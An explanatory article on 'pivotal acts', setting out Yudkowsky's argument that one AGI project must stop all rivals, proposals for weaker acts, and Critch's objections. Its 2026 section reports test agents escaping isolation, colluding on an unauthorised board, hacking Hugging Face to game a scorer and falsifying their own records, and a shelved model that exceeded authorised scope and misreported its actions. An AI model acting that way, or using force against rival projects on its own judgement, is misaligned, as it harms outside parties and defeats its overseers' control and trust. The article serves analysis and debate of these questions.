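# Unilateral and multilateral pivotal acts: what it would take to prevent rival AGI projects from being built

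## What a pivotal act is, and what makes one unilateral or multilateral

A pivotal act is an action that settles, or greatly improves, humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. In most of the debate, it means more narrowly a step that stops anyone from building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that destroys the world. An AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. People who think such a step may be necessary disagree about who should take it. Some would leave it to the first project to build AGI, some would leave it to a state or an alliance, and some want governments to agree on a halt. Others think no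 such step is needed.

The argument starts from the claim that an unaligned AGI could kill everyone. (Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its operators, or people at large, intend.) Many people in the field agree that this is possible. In 2023 the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Affirmative safety*, 2024). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of Yudkowsky's reasoning, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. The MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), treating loss of control, with extinction as the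 likely result, as the default outcome of near-term superintelligence.

Most parties also accept that one safe project does not stop the next unsafe one. *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that aligning a single powerful AI is not enough, because people are safe only if nobody can ever build an unaligned one. It proposes regulating hardware and data, since the leading labs did not seem to be planning a pivotal act. People can therefore accept this claim without favouring action by one project.

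It is also much more contested than the claim about extinction. If defences can keep pace with whatever an unsafe AI might do, the world could tolerate some unsafe projects. Proponents of "defensive acceleration" hope to achieve this by investing heavily in protective technology. Barnett and Scher, who trace the idea to a 2023 proposal by Buterin, are pessimistic about it because some weapons, such as biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

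### The definition and its history

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as actions "that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Almost nothing people do meets this standard. The few acts that meet it upset the gameboard, in Arbital's phrase, which means they decisively settle a win or drastically raise its probability.

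Arbital calls this a guarded term, meaning one that users should take care not to stretch, because stretching it can feed a particular kind of self-deception. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant proposes a paper on self-driving vehicles and unemployed truckers because he knows he can finish it. Asked what this has to do with extinction, he answers that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries will find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Every link may be true, but the paper is one small influence among a great many, and it barely changes the odds of survival.

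Two of Arbital's examples show what counts as pivotal. One is an AI confined to outputting machine-checkable proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems that people chose beforehand. It would be quite safe and useful to mathematicians, but it does not qualify because nobody has named a theorem whose proof would save the world. The other is an AI that scans fifty human researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they do a century of work in under four days. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, and they have not stopped any rival, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because it replaces a rushed effort with one that has almost unlimited time.

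Using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising is a pivotal act. Arbital adds that, ideally, the AI would do this only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Most of the later debate has been about acts of this kind. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis, and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify as pivotal acts.

Arbital classes a unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies as only a borderline pivotal act. The page gives no reason. A plausible one is that monitoring holds off the danger only while the regime lasts and leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The classification matters because many multilateral proposals look rather like this one.

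The meaning of "pivotal" has also changed. It originally covered every event that decided humanity's fate, including an AI exterminating humanity. This made questions such as "how hard are pivotal acts?" nearly useless, since destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In late 2021, Arbital's definition changed to include only good events, as researchers had come to use the word. Bad ones are now called "existential catastrophes". Older texts may still use "pivotal" in the wider sense.

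Arbital illustrates how large a difference an act must make to be pivotal by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary systems, such as a chess program or a trading program, and turning them over doesn't change the rest of the deck. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for fatal ones. The dealing continues until an ace appears or some other card stops it. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that slows the dealing by 1% is not pivotal either. A joker that permanently keeps every ace out of play would be hugely significant, but Arbital does not call it good, presumably because it also rules out the red aces.

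The comparison settles only the extreme cases. It doesn't show how to classify a card that raises the odds from 50% to 65%, and Arbital concedes that nobody would need this qualitative sorting if there were solid numbers for each intervention.

People have stretched the term "pivotal act" most by applying it to delaying AGI. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter answered that delay can qualify if there is a plan for using the time. For example, if a second plan is sure to succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives, then six years of delay is enough.

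Proposals for an agreed halt face the same test. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that a five-year pause might cut the risk substantially and still be too short. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) ties the end of a limit to progress in safety research and in society's resilience to AI's effects, such as stronger cyberattacks. Signatories might let a council of experts approve any relaxation, but they might also disagree with the council, for example over how much weight to give mass unemployment relative to the danger of rogue AI.

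### The dispute over the term

Raemon wanted people to use the term correctly, but one commenter on the post wanted them to stop using it. He thought it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to dream up heroic ones. He gave the example of nuclear power plants. Firefighters might rescue a plant by emergency cooling, and armed police could in principle have prevented Chernobyl by storming the control room, but most of a plant's safety comes from many layers of defence that keep small failures from spreading. He also challenged readers to name a single pivotal act from the past three billion years. He wanted people to look for steady forces, such as profit or engineering culture, that gradually change the course of development. He argued that developers may come to want much of alignment anyway because aligned systems perform better, but he did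 not claim that this incentive would be enough.

A defender of the term replied that AGI is new, so the rarity of such acts in the past is weak evidence. He argued that people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to recognize an exception to it, and that in this case relying on the rule for too long is fatal. He thought vague plans feel more hopeful than concrete ones mainly because nobody has worked through them. Raemon took a middle position, saying that many plans sound helpful but would not end the period of acute danger, even in combination, and that people who dislike the idea of a pivotal act should stop using the term rather than dilute its meaning. The critic conceded that it is worth asking what safe outcome any plan implies.

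The power-plant comparison works well for a single plant with a single operator. But if one safe project does not stop the next unsafe one, every new project is like another plant, possibly in another country, and the layers around the existing plants do not protect anyone from it. If later projects will mostly be safe, or if others can contain the unsafe ones, the critic is right and the search for one decisive act is a distraction. Much of the disagreement over the word depends on which of these conditions holds.

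*Pivotal Acts might Not be what You Think they are*, a 2023 post, objects to a cruder misunderstanding, that many people take "pivotal act" to mean "deploy AGI to take over the world". The example of the fifty researchers shows that the term doesn't mean this. Still, the acts that matter most to this debate do involve stopping everybody else, and suspicion about who would do the stopping is fair.

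### Who decides, who acts and who consents

The definition allows a pivotal act to have more than one actor. A moratorium would qualify if the major governments enforced it for long enough and used the time well. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch agrees that humanity should change course and objects only to relying on one person, institution or AI for the whole change. He calls the alternative, involving many actors, a pivotal process.

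"Unilateral or multilateral" runs together three questions: who decides, who carries the act out, and whether those it stops have consented. In the strict sense an act is unilateral when one project or state decides on it and carries it out without the consent of those it binds. The usual candidates for the job fall out like this:

| Actor | Who decides | Who carries it out | Have those it stops consented? |
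|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its leadership | The company, with its own AGI | No |
| Single state | Its government | Its agencies or a national AI project | Domestic firms are under its law; foreign projects have not |
| Alliance | Member governments | The members, or the strongest member for the rest | Members have; outsiders have not |
| Treaty body | Signatory states, under shared rules | Inspectors and the signatories' own authorities | Signatories have, while they remain in; other states have not |
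| Joint project | The states that govern it | The project, which replaces the members' own | Members have; outsiders have not |

The approach in each row has advocates or at least a worked-out scenario. Barnett and Scher describe a US national project that would establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). *Taking control* (2023) urged governments to work towards an international organisation to regulate advanced AI.

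The number of parties that decide on an act is a poor guide to consent. If thirty governments voted to disable a data centre in a country outside their alliance, they would call the act multilateral, but that country would call it an attack. Conversely, states could commission one company by treaty to act for all of them, so that a single actor carried out what they had all agreed to. Mutual sabotage is neither clearly unilateral nor clearly multilateral. In Barnett and Scher's scenario of that kind, rival states keep AI development slow by threatening each other's projects. Many states act, but each decides alone and none has consented to what the others do. The last column would be a plain yes only if every country were a member, and even then only for governments.

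### First mover, decisive strategic advantage and task AGI

The first mover is the project or state that has AGI before its rivals. *Practically a Book Review*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the first mover's problem in Yudkowsky's scenario. Careful people are the first to be able to build AGI, and they must find a way to use that ability without creating a catastrophic superintelligence themselves or wasting their lead until someone more reckless catches up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic model of whether states would race or pause, has a frontrunner and a laggard and treats the gap between them and the size of the winner's advantage as separate variables.

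The largest advantage a winner could gain is called a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as a lead, in technology and in other respects, big enough to give its holder "complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that what counts as decisive depends on the period, since weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue its adversaries but leaves nuclear deterrence intact, while a "strategic monopoly" overturns deterrence as well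 and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that the state leading AGI development need not gain a decisive military advantage if AGI spreads gradually through many economies, as industrial technology did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that very fast progress, with AIs building better AIs, makes loss of control more likely, even though it is supposed to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A state that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

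They then apply this doubt to a payoff table for two states. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. They had given the lone racer 4, but lowered this because domination is less certain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant, because a state still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on a further argument, that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

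Stopping rival AGI projects is a narrower aim than dominating the world, so a first mover might manage it with less than a decisive strategic advantage. How much less depends on how hard the rivals resist and what kind of AGI the first mover has. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a task AGI as one that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough in scope to be completed with a bounded amount of effort. Bostrom calls this a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

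A task AGI is attractive because it might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they meant, both before and during the work, and its builders can limit its power to what the task requires. Telling an AI how to do one thing without terrible side effects, though still hard, may also be simpler than telling it everything people value. Arbital describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The limited AI must still be able to perform a pivotal act, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe but can't do anything. The difficulty is finding a pivotal act such that an AI able to do that, and not much else, would be much safer to build.

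A task AGI also leaves its users in charge, which creates a moral hazard for as long as they use it. A system that can stop every rival AGI project at their command can probably do other things they order. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Friederich's warning that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AGI may have far more power than any present technology gives.

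In the discussion below Arbital's page, Christiano doubted that the design was practical. He argued that an AI which needs human involvement in every medium- or long-term decision would be at a big disadvantage, and that the AI could instead predict what its users would say and act on that. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people well enough to rely on the predictions is probably much harder than getting an AI to carry out one modest order with few side effects. He thought there was a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a task AGI.

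## The case for one AGI project stopping the others

The best-known argument that one project must stop the others comes from Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons why he expects AGI to kill everyone. Some early points describe what somebody would have to do about rival projects. These read like a recommendation on their own, but most of the later points explain why he thinks nobody knows how to do it safely.

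### The argument step by step

Points 4 to 7 and point 9 of the list carry the core of the argument. Put as premises and conclusions, they run:

1. Soon after one project can build an AGI that could destroy the world, others will be able to as well, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods.
2. If the leading projects all hold back, they only postpone the danger, since weaker and weaker actors gain the same ability.
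3. Building a weak, harmless AI doesn't help either, because it does not stop the next project from building a strong one.
4. So while only one or a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it to do something very large, which prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.
5. No AI that is safe merely because it is weak can do anything that large.
6. So the AI that does it must be capable of killing everyone, and its builders must have designed it so that it doesn't.

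The case depends heavily on how quickly other projects catch up. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. Elsewhere on the list the next project arrives after six months, a year or three years, and he doesn't show how he reached any of these figures. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly forecasts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match OpenAI's at one dangerous ability, breaking into computer systems. This is only one company's forecast, but it runs against that company's interest in a lasting lead.

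The claim that restraint only delays the danger has an exception. Yudkowsky says the time limit remains unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide. He did not think this was likely, and pointed out that some large labs had leaders who openly disdained talk of AGI safety. But MIRI later proposed a treaty to bring about such a halt. The argument therefore supports action by one project only if a worldwide halt is politically unachievable.

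Like Arbital's painted rock, an AI that is merely harmless does not stop other projects from building a dangerous one. *AGI Ruin* makes this point with a sponge, since building one does not stop Facebook AI Research (Yudkowsky's stock example of a careless lab) from destroying the world six months later. People often ask him why we can't use AI only for some task that sounds safe. He nearly always answers that the task actually requires powerful and dangerous cognition, or that doing it would not stop the next project.

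These steps could be taken by a company, a government or several labs working together, with or without the consent of others. The argument favours a single project because time is short. If six months separate the first AGI from a fatal one, there is little time to negotiate. Andrew Critch has criticised the whole approach, arguing that planning for such an act does harm well before anyone has an AGI to carry it out.

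### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a large enough act is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that most AI runs on). He imagines an AGI building nanomachines that find and destroy them all over the world. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if anyone is outraged by the idea, he can answer that "I don't actually advocate doing that; it's just a mild overestimate" of the power required.

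He thinks a project that intended to carry out a pivotal act should choose an easier one. Nanomachines that had to find every GPU would have to work in an extremely complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He used the example anyway because every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can respectably advocate in public, and he wanted an example he could truthfully disown.

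The example is most useful as a test of proposals for aligning AI. Yudkowsky asks how a proposal would align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many proposals fail, either because the system they describe clearly couldn't do anything that powerful or because a system that could would not be easy to align. For example, a method for making a chatbot polite may work well for that purpose and still fail the test.

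The GPU-burning example is harder to use as a gauge of the power required. Yudkowsky calls it a "mild" overestimate but names no smaller act that would be enough, so a reader can't check. If a much smaller act would do, the AI could be much weaker, and the argument would lose a good deal of its force. The example could also be an underestimate, because people could make new GPUs after the old ones were burned. A lasting act would have to stop them, and that begins to look like governing the world. One reader suggested nanomachines that keep destroying chips, but another replied that engineers would probably find hardware outside the machines' definition of a GPU. So even if the nanomachines are physically possible, it is not obvious that the real requirement is lower than the example.

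### Whether a weaker act would do

A "weak pivotal act" would avoid most of the danger, but it has to meet three requirements at once. The AI must be passively safe, meaning too weak to pose a threat even if it is misaligned. The act must be strong enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. And people must not already be able to do it without the AI, since otherwise there would be no reason to wait for the AI.

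Yudkowsky says that nothing meets all three. The people running rival projects don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would like to stop them. To overcome their resistance, a project needs an AI that can work out things its own staff couldn't, and an AI like that is no longer weak. He contrasts burning all GPUs with using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks the second would be "cool" but wouldn't make any careless lab stop.

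This is a plausibility argument, not a proof. It rests partly on nobody having named a weak pivotal act despite years of looking. That is only weak evidence that no such act exists, because *AGI Ruin* also says that pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, and anyone who had a good one would have the same reason as Yudkowsky to keep quiet about it. One sympathetic commentator made this point soon after *AGI Ruin* came out, and added that human thinking isn't passively safe either, so people might manage a pivotal act without AGI.

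Another way to weaken the requirement is to build an AI with very uneven abilities, such as one that is superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than a person at hacking or persuasion. Yudkowsky replies that abilities learned for one task carry over to others. An AI that learns to drive red cars, for example, can also drive blue ones. This is convincing for tasks that similar, but chemistry and persuasion are less alike, and finding out how far skill in one carries over to the other requires experiments.

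#### A confined system that writes a textbook

The most detailed counter-proposal in the online discussion of the list limits the AI to writing. Developers would train a language model to the level of, say, ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's calibre working for twenty years, cut it off from the outside world, and ask it for a textbook on AI alignment. Experts would then check the book. To guard against sabotage, the developers could reset the model, have it write several more textbooks with no knowledge of the earlier ones, and compare the proofs. They could also ask different models, or switch off parts of a model and see how the text changed.

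The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Its author also argued that people evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything would overtake us in mathematics long before it could fool a room of experts.

A textbook wouldn't stop other projects by itself, but Yudkowsky's preamble suggests that a good one would be nearly as useful as a pivotal act. He writes that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. A project with such a textbook and a lead of more than six months would therefore be in a good position. To reject the proposal, he has to show that the AI would be dangerous or that its book would be impossible to check, because he can't argue that the book would be useless.

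Defenders of Yudkowsky's view argued that an AI able to write a book on how to solve alignment must understand deception very well, because the problem is mostly about how agents build other agents and how they deceive, rather than about proving hard theorems. The design in the book must also withstand hackers, so the AI would need a superhuman sense of how systems get attacked. *AGI Ruin* also denies that any output could be both pivotal and safely checkable by people. If the operators can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky compares a superintelligent plan to an air conditioner shown to someone from the thirteenth century, who could study the design and still not see why the air comes out cold.

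The proposal's author replied that people can be excellent at computer security and poor at manipulating others, and that no human deceiver has ever faced people who could wipe his memory and run him again as often as they liked.

The claim about checking seems too strong as a general rule, because people verify proofs they could never have found. But a proof establishes only its theorem. Someone still has to judge whether the theorem means that the AI will leave people alone, and a subtle error or deliberate trick would do the most harm at that step. Checking also takes time. Experts might understand an unfamiliar design after several years of study, but Yudkowsky expects the next project to arrive sooner than that.

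#### Predictive models that do safety research

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a different kind of AI, a large language model treated as a predictor of the world. It learns to predict the text that ends up in its training data, much as another model might learn to predict what a camera will show. To do this well, it needs some knowledge of the world that produced the text. A model that only predicts makes its best guess at what comes next and has no plans of its own.

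The developers then steer the model by conditioning it on an observation. The model infers what sort of world would have produced that observation and predicts what else one would observe there. For example, they might condition on a researcher starting an alignment project and ask for the results observed a year later. To answer, the model has to predict the research itself, so people could obtain the output of long research efforts that never took place.

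Hubinger and colleagues think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models. They expect prediction to be easier to instil than other objectives because it is simple. But they also describe "potentially fatal" problems. The main one is that the model may end up predicting the output of another AI without anyone realising it. The model infers causes from observations, so if people condition on a brilliant alignment paper from some future year, the most likely author may be a dangerous AI, and the model would then write what that AI would write. People also can't condition directly on facts. They can specify that a document appears to come from a human researcher, but not that it does.

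*AGI Ruin* came out before this paper, but one of its points applies. Yudkowsky doubts that imitating human text can produce a powerful system unless the system contains inner intelligences that work out how people think, and by then it is no longer really imitating. Hubinger and colleagues would accept part of this, since they limit their hopes to slightly superhuman tasks. That level of ability may be enough to speed up research but is far short of what stopping every rival would take, so their approach would need the research to produce something stronger before the project lost its lead.

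Developers have also moved away from the pure predictors that the proposal needs. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether a model still counts as a predictor after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The most capable systems of 2026 are trained heavily with reinforcement learning, and their developers run them as agents that pursue tasks for long periods. A project could still build a pure predictor, but it would give up methods that its competitors use.

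Neither proposal refutes the claim that weak pivotal acts don't exist, but both show that the claim depends on the open question of whether AI will be able to do the decisive research before it can deceive the people checking it.

### An AI that must work on its first real use

If no weak pivotal act exists, the plan works only if an AI strong enough to stop all rival projects is trustworthy the first time anyone uses it for that. *AGI Ruin* calls this first use the "first critical try". Developers can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems because people survive them, but if a system strong enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky compares an AGI doing something pivotal to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its designers' precautions hold.

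He would accept an AGI that could carry out the task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks a team that managed this could probably get the risk below 5% with slightly more effort, because nearly all the difficulty is in bringing the risk down from near-certain death.

Whether these odds are worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is if the project doesn't act. Let *a* be the chance that the acting AI causes a catastrophe, *s* the chance that it stops the rivals if it doesn't, and *d* the chance that the rivals cause a catastrophe if nobody stops them. Humanity survives with probability (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*(1 − *s*)) if the project acts, and 1 − *d* if it holds back. Suppose *s* is 50%. If *d* is 90%, acting gives better odds as long as *a* is below about 82%. If *d* is 20%, *a* has to be below about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, and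 the formula leaves out wars and tyrannies that the act might cause. But it shows why people who agree about how trustworthy an AI is can still disagree about whether to use it if their estimates of *d* differ.

The risk from the first project's AI also tends to rise and fall with the risk from its rivals. If alignment is easy, the first project's AI will probably be safe, but so will most of the others, so there is less reason to stop them. If alignment is extremely hard, the rivals' AIs will be deadly, but the first project's will be too. The case for acting alone is strongest in between, where only a careful team can succeed. That range is wider when there are many rivals, since one failure among them is enough to cause a catastrophe.

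Yudkowsky put the world on the hard side of this range. He wrote that the lethal problems were "out of reach" for the field as it stood in 2022, and that there was no plan for survival. By then, the task AGI described on Arbital, which would carry out limited orders and accept correction, looked unworkable to him. MIRI's researchers had failed to write down a coherent design for an agent that accepts being switched off but does not seek it. He compared training an AI to accept correction with teaching a system that understands arithmetic to make an exception and answer 555 for 222 + 222. The system might give that answer in training but abandon it on unfamiliar problems.

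*AGI Ruin* says that somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act but that nobody could do so safely with the methods available, so it is not a plan for a company to take over. Anyone who uses it to argue that one project should act has to be more optimistic about alignment than its author.

### The evidence of 2026

The AI systems of 2026 are far weaker than the one this plan needs, but they do real work with little supervision, so their behavior gives some evidence about whether AI systems stay within the limits people set. The most serious breach of those limits came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company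 that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined quickly. Two of the investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

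Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They were not trying to seize power. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale and to fool the scorer, not people. Agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but went ahead because it would help the group, though a few refused.

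The investigation was limited to six days at OpenAI and focused on about a week of activity. The three investigators let the company redact non-public information, but report that they disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. OpenAI's account agrees with theirs on the main points and calls the incident a "warning shot". It also stresses that the tests ran without many of the safeguards that protect its products. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if the system had been running.

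OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among these. The misconduct was concentrated where the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. Nobody knows how to stop every rival AGI project, so a first mover that gave its AI this task would be putting it under the same kind of pressure. The agents were also unreliable about whose orders counted. One paused because it thought it should not attack outside systems, then treated another agent's message telling it to go as authorisation. An AI with the power to stop the world's AGI projects would have to be much clearer about who is in charge of it.

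In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, but OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less unauthorised behaviour. An AI carrying out a pivotal act would need to be both very persistent and very obedient, so difficulty combining the two would be a problem.

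OpenAI's decision to hold the model back shows that a developer can catch such faults and act on them. It also fits Yudkowsky's argument that a lab that discovers its model is dangerous and refuses to run it has avoided one disaster but has not learned to build a safe model of the same strength, and that another lab may go ahead.

OpenAI reports in its safety overview and system card that GPT-6 Astra, the version it did release, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The tests described in the system card included a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

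These findings can be compatible, since a model can behave better in ordinary work but worse in a simulated hacking exercise. But a first mover would use its AI for something much more like the hacking exercise. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, also did worse than its predecessor on deception, so trustworthiness evidently does not rise steadily with each release.

### From present models to a far stronger one

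Failures in today's models are easier to interpret than successes. When agents break out of a test environment to cheat on the test, this shows that current training does not reliably keep AI within its limits, even when the AI is weak enough for people to shut down. The fault may be fixable. OpenAI traced it partly to training that had rewarded cheating and partly to agents having no safe way to give up on an impossible task, and it is now training models to stop and report such tasks. However, Yudkowsky warned that training against a detector of bad intentions also selects for intentions that are harder to detect.

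Good behaviour is harder to extrapolate, because a weak model has fewer options. It may respect its limits because it has good values, or because it sees no way to gain by ignoring them. Only a system strong enough to overpower its operators can really choose whether to respect its limits. *AGI Ruin* adds that a system which understands its situation can choose its visible behaviour to mislead the people testing it. The agents in July were already falsifying records to fool an automated scorer, which is a small step in this direction. Yudkowsky once reasoned that if deception of the programmers appears about as early as a typical alignment problem, then about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after deception does. He says this is a guess from ignorance, but it suggests that fixing the faults visible today might leave many others.

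Some people who have since revisited the list think this is too pessimistic. They argue that developers only have to align each model well enough to get to the next, with help from current models, rather than make the alignment methods used on GPT-3 work on a superintelligence in one leap. The sudden jump in ability that Yudkowsky expected to break many safeguards at once had not happened by early 2026, although AI was already doing much of the work of AI research.

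The July incident gives this view some support because serious misconduct appeared while people could still survive and study it. The agents also made little effort to hide their intentions. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents plotting to falsify their records showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which stated the plans plainly. OpenAI's monitors depend on agents leaving their reasoning undisguised. Mint reports that when another agent got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

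Going step by step works less well for a pivotal act because the last step is different. Two and a half hours is a quick response to a model that has reached a public chatbot, but it might be far too slow for one that can defeat the defences of every rival project. A careful team would want to spend years on the models in between, but the argument for acting alone assumes that it has perhaps six months before somebody else catches up. A shorter lead gives the team a stronger reason to act but leaves it with weaker evidence that the AI is ready.

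A project could expose a careless AI by giving it large, difficult, reversible tasks and checking whether it stops when told to. But the project couldn't rehearse the pivotal act itself because, as Yudkowsky points out, it couldn't fail a thousand times at burning all the GPUs without other people noticing.

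## The case for many institutions acting, or for defence without a stop

Andrew Critch, who coined the term "pivotal process", accepts most of the argument for stopping rival AGI projects. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (April 2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless people align it very carefully. He also agrees that if the first group with a safe AGI allows all other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. But he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows", because he doesn't think stopping the others is a job for whoever builds AGI first.

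Dozens of people had told him that it is, and when he pressed them, at least a dozen insisted they weren't joking. He was relieved that the leading companies did not seem to agree.

### What it costs to plan a unilateral act

Critch asks what would happen to an institution that spent years preparing to shut down every other AGI project by force. He uses "force" broadly to mean anything that violates or threatens to violate private property or the norms of public communication. That includes hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and flooding the media with AI-generated campaigns to get competitors shut down by law. It also includes demonstrating such powers and telling competitors to shut down "or else". A plan could therefore involve no violence against people and still have the harmful effects he describes.

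The institution would need staff who could tolerate a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Critch expects them to distrust neighbouring institutions, which would then avoid working with them, and to come to distrust each other. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well, some would leave for other employers, and a recruit who questioned the plan might look like a potential defector. If the team ever got a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut them down or prepare a defence.

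Competitors would also have more reason to race and take risks if they expected the winner to destroy everyone else's hardware, since they would stand to lose all influence over the future, including the chance to try their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, since an attack on a data centre could go wrong and hurt the people inside. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch added that a chief executive would have reason to fear the company's own developers, because someone willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might one day slip out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their employer.

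All of this is prediction, as Critch cites no company that tried such a plan. He had no obvious case to study, since he thought the leading companies had rejected it. His claim about racing is the easiest to doubt. One critic pointed out that AI companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so one more may not matter. But a competitor with this plan threatens a company's existence and possibly its staff, not just its market share, which could make rivals more reckless even if they were already racing.

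Another commenter agreed that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but thought that good people who happen to have an AI capable of one should take the opportunity. He didn't expect this norm to speed up the race, because people who want to seize power will ignore norms, and good teams should be equally happy for another good team to get there first. But teams can't easily tell who is good, so a company that knows its rivals follow this norm has much the same reason to fear them as if they had planned the act all along.

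### The gap in the argument

Critch also thinks the argument for a unilateral act is invalid. Even if someone has to stop unsafe projects, it doesn't follow that the owner of the first AGI has to do it, or that anyone has to use an AGI for it. A company will probably develop surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. It can demonstrate these to neutral but influential outsiders who hadn't believed them possible, and the outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He wants companies to contribute advice and infrastructure without doing all the work or making all the judgement calls.

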